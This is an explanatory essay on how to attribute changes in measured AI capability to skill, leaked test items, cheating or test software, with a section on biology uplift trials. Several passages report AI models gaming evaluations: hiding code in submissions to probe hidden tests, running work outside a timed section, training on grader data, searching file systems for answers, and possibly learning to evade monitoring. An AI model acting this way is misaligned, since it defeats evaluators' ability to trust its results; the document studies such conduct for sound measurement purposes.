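# Combining direct tests and proxies to explain a change in measured AI capability

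## Why a change in a proxy does not reveal its cause

AI capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as find flaws in software or guide a novice through laboratory work. The companies that build the models run these evaluations before release, as do some government institutes and independent research groups. The results affect which safeguards a model gets and how fast people think the field is moving. Much of this depends on comparing results over time. If a model tested in June scores higher than its predecessor did in January, it may be more capable. The score may also have risen because the newer model saw the test questions in training, because it ran inside better software, or because the evaluators changed their scoring rules.

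The *target capability* is the ability the evaluator wants to know about. In a *direct test*, the model, or a person using it, performs the task of interest or a close copy of it. A *proxy* is a quantity that usually changes with the target capability but does not test it directly, such as an index that averages many tests or a survey of programmers. *Other causes* are things besides the target capability that can change a measure.

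The most common instrument is the *benchmark*, which Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes as a chosen set of questions and answers for scoring a model. A *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, this length is the time a skilled human would need, not the time the model spends running. A model's *chain of thought* is the text it writes while working towards an answer, and its *activations* are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Developers save copies of a model, called *checkpoints*, at intervals during training, so an evaluator can give the same test to earlier and later versions.

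Some tests measure a capability more directly than others. Suppose the capability is finding software bugs. Having a model search a large program in current use for undiscovered flaws is about as direct as a test can be, though the evaluator then cannot tell how many flaws the model missed. Planting known flaws in small programs makes scoring easy but makes the test less like the real task. Multiple-choice questions about security are less direct still. No test of a broad capability is fully direct. Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that a word like "reasoning" gets its meaning from a network of relations, both to narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence and to neighbouring abilities such as working memory. On that view, no single task can represent reasoning, however faithfully a test reproduces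 that task.

The results of direct tests can also depend on things other than capability. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol its standard set of software tasks, which is a fairly direct test of software ability. METR reported that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) state in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a measurement supports an inference only in combination with a set of assumptions. Even inferring a model's expected performance on new questions of the same kind from its test score requires assumptions. They name three that together suffice: the test items are independent of the model (training on them breaks this), they are independent draws from one population of questions, and there are enough of them.

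A change in a score is in one respect easier to interpret than a single score, because an error that stays the same drops out of the difference. If the answer key is wrong on one question in twenty, both models' scores are off, but the gap between them may be roughly right. The comparison is unreliable if another influence on the scores, besides the models' capability, changed between the two measurements.

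### One equation with two unknowns

That suggests writing the change in a measure as a sum:

> change in the measure = (sensitivity to capability × change in capability) + (sensitivity to another cause × change in that cause) + error

*Sensitivity* is how much the measure moves when the capability, or the other cause, changes by one unit. Each term is a sensitivity multiplied by a change, so a cause that did not change does not move the measure, even if the measure is very sensitive to it.

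*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides the observed change in a language model's answers into a part due to the trait, a part due to the testing method, and random error. It notes that single-score leaderboards implicitly assume that the method part is about zero. The paper restricts its geometric version to tasks where meaning shifts gradually, which rules out arithmetic and program code. The sum above needs no geometry, but it assumes that the effects are additive and that the sensitivities stay constant over the range in question.

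An invented example shows how little one measure can settle. A capability index rises by 10 points between two models. Its sensitivity to the capability, C, is 1.0. Its sensitivity to familiarity, F, is also 1.0, where familiarity means how much material resembling the test questions the model met in training. Leaving random error aside:

> C + F = 10

A 10-point rise in the index could be 10 points from capability and none from familiarity, 10 from familiarity and none from capability, or a gain of 14 from capability and a loss of 4 from familiarity. Running the index again would reduce the random error but would not show how much of the rise came from each.

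Now the evaluator writes a fresh test after both models have finished training. Its sensitivity to capability is 0.9. Its sensitivity to familiarity is 0.2 rather than zero, because new questions always resemble old ones somewhat. The fresh test rises by 5.5:

> 0.9C + 0.2F = 5.5

Substituting 10 − C for F gives 0.7C = 3.5, so C = 5 and F = 5, which means half of the rise in the index came from capability.

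Suppose the evaluator had used a near-copy of the index instead of a fresh test, with sensitivities of 0.9 and 0.8, and it had risen by 8.5. The same substitution gives 0.1C = 0.5, so C is again 5. If the readings are exact, the near-copy works as well as the fresh test. We can check the effect of a small error by solving again with both tests reading 0.3 points too high, which nobody would notice.

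| Test used alongside the index | Sensitivity to C | Sensitivity to F | Observed rise | Estimate of C | Estimate of C if the test reads 0.3 too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh test | 0.9 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 5 | 5.4 |
| Near-copy of the index | 0.9 | 0.8 | 8.5 | 5 | 8 |

The estimate moves by about 0.4 with the fresh test but by 3 with the near-copy, which leads the evaluator to report that most of the rise was capability. To recover C from the near-copy, the evaluator divides by its sensitivity of 0.1, which multiplies every error in the near-copy by ten. How well a test separates the two causes depends on the ratio of its sensitivities to them. A test with sensitivities of 0.5 and 0.5 would rise by 5 however the index's rise was split between the two causes, so it would only measure the same sum a second time.

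The calculation also assumes that the sensitivities are known. If the fresh test's true sensitivity to familiarity were 0.4, the same observed figures would give C = 3 instead of 5.

### Triangulation

Evaluators rarely know a sensitivity to one decimal place. More often they know that a cause affects a measure, and in which direction. Epidemiologists have long combined knowledge of this sort, a practice they call *triangulation*.

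*Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines triangulation as strengthening a causal conclusion by combining approaches whose main sources of bias differ and are largely unrelated. At a minimum, researchers must use two approaches, and preferably more, that address the same causal question. They must also allow for the period each approach covers, state its main biases and, where they can, say which way each bias pushes the result. Ideally, some of the approaches err in opposite directions.

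Their example of breastfeeding and later body mass index (BMI) shows why it helps to know the direction of a bias. In studies that followed mainly people of European origin, those who had been breastfed tended to have a lower BMI. Such studies probably exaggerate any benefit, because in a country like Britain better-off mothers breastfeed more and their children differ in many other ways. In the low- and middle-income countries that researchers compared with Britain, affluence had little to do with breastfeeding or poorer mothers breastfed more, and the association with BMI disappeared. A trial in Belarus randomly assigned 17,046 new mothers to a breastfeeding promotion programme or to usual care. The programme greatly changed how mothers fed their babies but did not change the children's BMI at ages six and eleven. The trial also had a possible bias, since the programme might have encouraged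 healthier habits in general, but that bias would have created an apparent benefit, so it cannot explain why the trial found none.

The same reasoning applies to an AI model, and it works without knowing the size of a test's bias. A benchmark whose questions have been public for years probably overstates progress, so a higher score is weak evidence that the model improved, but an unchanged score is good evidence that it didn't. If the evaluators had only a day to learn how to prompt the new model, their test probably understates progress, so a higher score is strong evidence of improvement.

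Triangulation needs the right mix of measures. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* (2024) therefore treats it as mainly a matter of planning, with researchers choosing complementary approaches in advance. But an evaluator explaining a change that has already happened must often make do with existing measures.

### Bounds from errors of known direction

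Measures that err in opposite directions can also give a range for C. In the index example, if the evaluator knows only that familiarity did not fall, C is at most 10. If a separate test, also with a sensitivity of 1.0 to capability, rose by 4 under conditions that held the new model back, C is at least 4. The evaluator can then conclude that capability rose by between 4 and 10 points without estimating either bias. Lawlor and colleagues left the calculation of such bounds to later work. *Evidence triangulation in health research* (Gutierrez, Glymour and Davey Smith, 2025) says that where the directions of bias are clear, the true effect probably lies between the estimates that err upwards and those that err downwards.

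Scoring cheating attempts two ways is less useful when the results are far apart, as they were in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually counts these attempts as failures, which understates the model's capability if it could have done some of the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes overstates it if it could not. R&D World, a trade magazine, reported a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours when the attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these numbers a robust measurement.

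Even that range is less certain than it looks, for two reasons. If some cheating escaped detection, the strict figure includes false successes and may not be a lower bound. The upper figure lies where the test can barely measure capability. A test becomes less sensitive to capability as models approach the top of its range, and an estimate there depends on very few tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's set are meant for lengths of 16 hours or more.

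### When agreement proves little

If several measures rise together, it is tempting to count them as several confirmations. Kearns comes close to this when he suggests that with many benchmarks of mathematical reasoning, each with its own defects, the law of large numbers alone should improve the estimate. That holds for errors that are independent of one another. Average a hundred benchmarks that all read 3 points high because the models trained on the same websites from which the questions came, and the average reads 3 points high. (Kearns himself does not stop at averaging.)

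Epidemiologists also warn that different methods can agree because they share a bias. Lawlor and colleagues do not count applying different statistical techniques to one dataset as triangulation, because the techniques share the same faulty measurements and missing variables, so any agreement is likely to be on the wrong answer. The commentary *Triangulation in biomedical research* adds that a data source that misclassifies who fell ill can bias quite different methods in the same direction. Gutierrez and colleagues concede that triangulation may add no confidence if all the biases are similar in direction and size.

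The worked example could have this problem. Suppose that between the two models the evaluator also improved the test software, which gives the model tools and instructions. The improvement is worth 3 units, and the index and the fresh test respond to it with sensitivities of 1.0 and 0.9, the same as their sensitivities to capability. If capability actually rose by 2 and familiarity by 5, the index still goes up by 10 and the fresh test by 5.5. The evaluator solves the two equations and gets C = 5 instead of 2, with no sign of an error. Another test run on the same software would not expose the mistake if it, too, were as sensitive to the software as to capability.

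Measuring something else can expose the cause of a change in a proxy. Campbell and Fiske (1959) made this point about psychological tests in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They treated every test as a "trait-method unit", which combines the trait the test is supposed to measure with a method that could also be used to measure other traits. Both affect the scores, so nobody can separate their effects using only one method.

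Campbell and Fiske asked researchers to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and to put all the correlations in one table. Measures of the same trait by different methods should agree (*convergent validity*), and measures of different traits should diverge (*discriminant validity*). The correlation between two methods for one trait should be clearly above zero and higher than the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method. Ideally, it should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. The pattern of correlations among the traits should look the same whichever method one uses.

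Published tests did badly by this standard. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of a child's courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of the child's honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. Most of the 0.74 therefore probably came from the raters liking some children and not others, rather than from a link between courtesy and honesty. In a study of rats, hunger and thirst measured with an activity wheel correlated at 0.87, about as closely as each measure correlated with a repeat of itself, whereas hunger measured with the wheel and hunger measured with a different apparatus correlated at 0.48.

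These are correlations across individuals at one time, but the idea also applies to changes over time. The evaluator in the example should add a control test that runs on the new test software, uses unfamiliar questions, and measures a skill that the new model's training should not have affected. If only the software affects the control score, with a sensitivity of 1.0, the score rises by 3. The evaluator then has three equations for three unknowns, and the estimate of C drops from 5 to its true value of 2.

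Epidemiologists call this a negative control. Lawlor and colleagues took one for the breastfeeding question from a survey that had asked parents whether pigeons had got into their house. Breastfeeding has no effect on pigeons, so any association between the two must come from how the families differed. Breastfed children were less likely to be obese at seven, and they were less likely by the same margin to have had pigeons in the house.

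A good control is harder to find for a language model. Campbell and Fiske advised including traits that one expects to be independent, and they warned that a test can be shown to be distinct only from the traits measured alongside it. Scores on most benchmarks rise together as models grow, so there may be no skill that stays the same while others improve. If there isn't, a rise in the control does not show that the software caused the change. Rerunning the old model on the new software is often a better check.

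### Measures that respond at different times

Measures of one capability can also disagree. Campbell and Fiske offered three explanations: neither method is adequate, one of them measures something else, or the supposed trait is not a single thing. When the evidence is a change over time, the measures may also disagree because they refer to different dates.

Some measures, such as benchmarks, show a change immediately, because an evaluator can run them on a new model the day it arrives or on each checkpoint during training. Measures that depend on how people use a model tend to respond late, since programmers need time to learn what a new tool is good for, and a firm's output changes only after its programmers' habits do. Other measures describe a past period. A survey about the last six months gives roughly an average over those months. A six-month trial covers the models its volunteers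 had at the time, and newer ones may have been released before the results came out.

In an invented example, capability rises by 6 points on 1 April and then stays level. A test given that day also shows a rise of 6. A perfectly accurate survey at the end of June, covering the half-year since January, shows an average rise of only 3 because the increase came halfway through. An evaluator who forgets the dates will wrongly conclude that leaked questions or something similar inflated the test by 3 points. The next survey, at the end of December, shows a further rise of 3, which looks like new progress even though capability did not change in that half-year.

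This is why Lawlor and colleagues make the timing of each approach a separate condition. They discuss three kinds of study of how much lower blood pressure reduces coronary heart disease. Drug trials, which lasted 4.6 years on average, found the smallest effect. Studies that followed people for about 13 years found a larger one. Genetic studies found the largest. They compare people whose inherited variants give them higher or lower blood pressure from birth, so they cover about 55 years. The known biases should have produced the reverse order, because they exaggerate the effect in the trials and the follow-up studies but barely affect the genetic studies. Once the researchers accounted for duration, the three results were broadly consistent.

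Sometimes a difference in timing has a regular enough effect to correct for. Gutierrez and colleagues note that trials lasting about five years find roughly 40% of the effect of lowering LDL cholesterol that genetic studies find over a lifetime, and that this ratio is stable enough to allow, in principle, a combined estimate. A similar ratio between a survey and a same-day test would have to stay stable while developers replaced their models every few months, which seems unlikely. It is simpler to make the periods match, either by asking the survey's respondents only about June or by rerunning the test on the model they used in the spring.

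## Benchmark scores that rise through leaked answers, cheating or different test software

The simplest change to study is a higher score on a fixed benchmark, because both models answer the same questions and differences in timing rarely matter. The higher score still has at least four possible causes: more skill, *leaked test items* (questions or answers that appeared in the model's training data), cheating during the test, and better *test software* (known as a harness). *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) warns that one total score can mix general capability with benchmark-specific effects and test artefacts in unknown proportions, and an index that averages many benchmarks can have the same problem.

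### Faulty tests and leaked solutions in SWE-bench

SWE-bench tests whether a model can solve real software problems. Each problem includes a report of a bug or missing feature in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the project's code from before a human resolved it. The model changes the code without seeing the tests that grade it, and succeeds only if every test passes. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of progress.

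By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a review of 138 problems that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and the review found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required one particular implementation. For example, one test imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not ask for.

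The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model kept failing, which is about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. Selecting problems this way would also tend to miss the opposite fault, where tests are so lax that an incomplete fix passes, because models rarely fail such tests.

Tests that reject correct solutions lower scores and shrink the differences between models. If 16% of the problems are impossible, a model that improves by 10 points on the other problems gains about 8.4 points on the benchmark, and no model can score above about 84% through skill alone.

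Leaked answers raise benchmark scores. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. The model's chain of thought mentioned that the Django project had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and a chat version of GPT-5.2 about every problem, for up to 15 turns each. For some problems, all three could reproduce the human fix or details of the description word for word. Gemini 3 Flash did it when given only a problem's identifier.

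These two faults interact. When a test requires a name that the problem doesn't state, a model that remembers the name can pass where one that has to invent it would fail, so exposure raises scores most on the faulty problems. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported a score of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified. If 82 problems are faulty, Mythos Preview must have passed at least 51 of them. It may have remembered what the tests required. It may also have worked out from the surrounding code what the project's maintainers would have done, which is a real skill.

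OpenAI had recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public tasks. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each one and a researcher made the final decision, which led to 200 being judged broken. In a separate review of the flagged tasks, five engineers examined each one, and their verdicts marked 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all the tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable as written.

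The broken tasks cannot explain the rise, because they were just as broken when the best score was 23.3%. But they do suggest that skill is not the whole explanation. The engineers thought lax tests, which raise scores, were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. About another quarter of the tasks had faults that should make a good solution fail, so skill alone should give a score of at most roughly 75%, and the best model had scored higher. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

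In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, any hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaks and a second score on a cleaner subset. The second score would be the most useful for explaining a change, because if the newer model's lead shrinks on the cleaner subset, part of the lead came from the faulty or leaked problems.

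### Checks for leaked answers

Anthropic tested whether memorised solutions explained Mythos Preview's SWE-bench lead over its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. The lead was 13 points on SWE-bench Verified and 24 on SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic had a Claude model compare every solution with the human one and estimate the probability that it was memorised, looking for signs such as identical comments in the code. It then removed every problem on which any model's solution looked suspicious. At the main cut-off, this removed 8–15% of each SWE-bench set and narrowed the lead by at most 3.5 points.

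I find this good evidence that copied solutions do not explain most of the lead.

Such a filter is less useful for detecting remembered details. If a solution shared a single parameter name with the human fix but was otherwise the model's own, the filter would classify it as original.

Answers to problems written after a model's training ended can't have leaked into its training data. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place on 21–22 March, after the cut-off for Mythos Preview's training data. Anthropic reported scores of 97.6% for Mythos Preview and 42.3% for Opus 4.6. The contest has only six problems, and two of the three AI models that graded the proofs were Anthropic's. But the lowest of the three grades counted, and a gap of 55 points is too large for lenient marking to explain. The gap is strong evidence of progress in mathematical proof, though it provides little evidence about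 fixing software.

When evaluators can't wait for new problems, they can rewrite old ones so that the correct answer changes. Anthropic found most of the questions and answers from CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, in its training data. It altered 100 items, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview and two competitors' models all scored higher on the altered items than on the originals, so seeing the originals in training had probably not helped much. For MMMU-Pro, another test whose images had leaked, Anthropic could not write enough equivalent questions, so it left the result out.

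A lower score on rewritten questions would have been harder to interpret. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, write a model's score on a question as a sum:

> score = true accuracy + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

One study reworded questions from two benchmarks and tested seven small open models. In 38 of 56 comparisons, the original wording gave a systematically different score from the average over rewordings, by as much as 15 points in either direction. Some models did worse on the original wording, which leaks would not explain. A model's score can therefore drop by chance on a single set of rewritten questions. Evaluators are less likely to mistake such a drop for evidence of leaks if they test several rewordings of each question or compare the result with that of a model that cannot have seen the originals.

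Private test questions can still leak, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can see every question an evaluator sends. In October 2026 an online commentator suggested that the Chinese company MiniMax had collected questions from the AA-Omniscience test in this way and trained its next model, M3.1 Flash, on them. The test has about 6,000 questions, of which only 600 are public. According to TecnoAndroid's *MiniMax M3.1 Flash sotto accusa*, the commentator altered one question so that its answer changed, and only M3.1 Flash gave the original answer. The accusation is unproven, and this experiment does little to support it, because the original question was public and could have entered any model's training data from the web.

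### Comparing the rise on old and fresh problems

Fresh problems can also show how much of a rise on an old benchmark came from leaks. In an invented example, an older model passes 40% of a public benchmark's problems and a newer model passes 70%. The evaluator then writes problems that neither model can have seen, and the older model passes 30% of these and the newer one 42%.

> excess rise on the old problems = (70 − 40) − (42 − 30) = 18 points

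Economists call this calculation *difference-in-differences*. It works even if the fresh problems are harder than the old ones, because each set serves as its own baseline. But it is valid only if, without leaks, the scores on both sets would have risen by the same amount, here 12 points.

That assumption can fail when the two sets differ greatly in difficulty. If the models passed only 5% and 9% of the fresh problems, subtraction would give an excess of 26 points. But going from 5% to 9% nearly doubles the odds of a pass, and the same improvement in odds would raise the pass rate on the old problems from 40% to 56%, leaving an excess of only 14 points. With the original figures, the two methods differ little, giving 18 and 17 points. The safest fresh problems are those on which the older model scores about as well as it does on the old ones.

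Faulty tests cause a different error. If 30% of the old problems reject correct solutions and none of the fresh ones do, a real gain of 12 points raises the score on the old set by only 8.4 points, and the true excess is 21.6 points.

The excess also includes anything else that favours the old problems, such as practice on tasks of the same style or solutions the model can look up during the test. The 12-point rise on the fresh problems may not all come from greater skill, because cheating and better test software can raise those scores too.

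### Cheating during the test

Even when a problem is new to a model, its answer may be stored on the computer that runs the test. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models unseen programming problems in an environment that contained no answers. Nearly every model looked for them anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. The models searched the project's history for the later fix, then the files where the version-control program Git stores that history, and then the whole file system for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. Because the environment contains no answers, searching for them can't raise the score, and the evaluator can count the attempts separately.

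Without such an environment, evaluators have to decide how to score the cheating attempts they detect. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same software. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

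METR's three time horizons depend on what it assumes the model would have done had it not cheated: 11.3 hours if it would have failed every time, 71 hours if it would have done as well as on its honest attempts, and more than 270 hours if it would have succeeded every time. The 71-hour estimate leaves out the attempts in which the model cheated, which discards the most informative data if models cheat mostly on the hardest problems, as Gui found. METR was left with no data for several long tasks. It relied instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing ones at software and research tasks.

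The usual way to detect cheating is to read the transcripts, the records of a model's actions. Anthropic found two new ways of cheating when it gave Mythos Preview a set of AI research tasks. In one task, the model had to speed up the training of a small language model. It moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed section, so the timer measured little more than looking up a result. In a forecasting task, it found the data that the grader would use and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic excluded the trials with such problems, and people checked every trial that had achieved a top score. The manual check matters because some of these tasks report only the best result, so a single undetected cheat could determine the score.

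Reading transcripts catches less cheating if models learn to hide what they do. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, which built the cheating test CheatBench, told IT Brew in *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that training may inadvertently teach models to evade monitoring. A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean that models are cheating less or that they are hiding it better.

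A model's rate of cheating also depends on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* (December 2026) describes tests by the company Gray Swan in which Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time. Other models in Gray Swan's tests ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%. When models differ this much, a benchmark that counts successful cheating as a pass can rank an honest model below a less skilled one that cheats.

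In the invented example, suppose the transcripts show that the newer model got 3 of its 42 points on the fresh problems by cheating, and that the older model did not cheat. Without cheating, the rise would have been 9 points if the newer model could have solved none of the problems it cheated on, and 12 points if it could have solved all of them.

### Different test software

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to discover the rules by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes running one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same public games with two kinds of software. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too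 long. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarised the older material. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Because the model and the games were the same, neither a change in the model's skill nor leaked answers can explain the difference.

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a still larger effect for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested the model on semi-private games with two software setups. Its Standard software carries forward only the notes the model saves, while a Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features for preserving reasoning and condensing long conversations.

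| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of reasoning effort as well as different software. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard software. With the Standard software for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, or about 55 points instead of 92.

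The software's effect depends on the model and, as the table shows, on how much the model reasons. Scores with the adapter are also so close to 100% that they could hardly go higher. The other 37 points therefore can't be treated as a fixed effect of the software. Measuring how much the newer model gains when both have the better software would require GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the same games with the Provider Adapter.

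Testing both models with the same software rules out software differences as a cause of the score change, but the choice of software can still affect the results. OpenAI argues that software that discards its models' earlier reasoning understates what they can do, because they train with that reasoning available and customers use them that way. OpenAI also benefits from higher scores. ARC Prize prefers a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models, and it now publishes both results because they measure different things.

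Time limits can affect scores as much as memory does. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, a model running on a slow server completes fewer steps before time runs out. Anthropic measured 82% for Mythos Preview under the standard rules and 92.1% with corrected tasks and a four-hour limit. Anthropic changed the tasks and the time limit together, so these figures don't show how much each contributed.

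In the invented example, suppose the evaluator had also switched to better software between testing the two models. Rerunning the older model on the fresh problems with the new software raises its score from 30% to 35%. After allowing for cheating, the newer model's lead on these problems falls from 9–12 points to 4–7 points, compared with 30 points on the public benchmark.

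## Biology tests that improved while a laboratory trial found no clear benefit

Testing whether a model helps an untrained person do laboratory biology takes months, because the evaluator has to watch the person work, whereas rerunning a model on fresh software problems takes days. *Uplift* is how much better or faster people do a task with a model than without it. Developers worry about uplift in biology because a model that lets beginners do a virologist's work might help someone make a weapon. In 2025 and 2026, models' scores on a written virology test rose well above those of human experts, but the largest laboratory trial so far found no clear uplift.

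### What the written tests measure

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio and academic partners released in April 2025. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks for the most likely cause, according to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields. Scores had already risen from 26.9% to 33.6% between two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released four months apart in 2024. By May 2026, the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

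The scoring makes these gains look larger than they otherwise might. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). If a question has five statements and errors on them are independent, a model that judges 85% of statements correctly gets 44% of the questions right, and one that judges 90% correctly gets 59%. A gain of five percentage points in accuracy per statement could therefore produce most of the rise between o3 and the 2026 models. The experts also had a limit of 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask colleagues, which a virologist with a failed experiment would normally do.

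Scores from different documents may not be comparable either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, counts 279 questions in the full test but leaves out the 172 that need images. It also describes the test as a measure of knowledge relevant to risk, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

Newer tests are closer to daily laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in November 2026 in which a model must interpret raw experimental data, including ambiguous images. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave models the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. This result comes from one run on 20 tasks, but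 it suggests that a model can be good at troubleshooting questions and still be poor at planning the next experiment.

### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct measurement of uplift. Between June and August 2025, the nonprofit Active Site brought 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into a Massachusetts laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models. Active Site then randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the misuse filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

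The five tasks stood in for the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. Participants had to work out for themselves which methods and supplies to use, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each came from. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Converted from percentages into people, the results were:

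| Task | AI group (of 77) | Internet group (of 76) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 63 | 59 | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 53 | 42 | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 12 | 14 | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 14 | 9 | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement (extension) | 8 | 5 | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

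All three core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group. More people in the AI group succeeded at virus production (14 against 9), but only 4 of those 14 also completed the other two core tasks, compared with 5 of the 9. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

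### Why nine completions settle so little

The researchers had planned for far more successes. They sized the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group (about 14 people) and 40.4% of the AI group (about 31) would finish. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% (about 9) and 27% (about 21).

With five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 to pass the trial's test of statistical significance, so the trial would have reported no significant effect even if access to models had doubled completions from five to ten. The interval of 0.24 to 2.62 is also consistent with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

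The observed counts are about 2.6 times as likely under no effect as under a doubling, if we give each hypothesis the baseline success rate that best fits the data. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now assign about 72% to no effect and 28% to a doubling, so the result falls well short of refuting a doubling.

The trial is more informative about large percentage-point effects. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 points in favour of the internet to 6.9 points in favour of AI, so the 15-point gain that forecasters expected looks very unlikely for these models and these beginners. A doubling from 6.6% would add only 6.6 points, which the trial cannot exclude. The result is therefore reassuring about the risk that models will make most beginners competent, but a doubling would matter a good deal if the concern is a few successes among many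 attempts.

### Partial success

One explanation for the null result is that the full sequence was too hard for either group, which would hide any benefit. The results for single tasks and steps give this some support. Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks, which lets the more common successes inform the estimates for the rarer ones. The model estimated a 1.42-fold benefit on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that there was any benefit. Its direct estimate for three tasks together was 1.32-fold (0.69 to 2.35), well below the cube of 1.42. The researchers decided on this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is better treated as a reason for another trial than as a finding.

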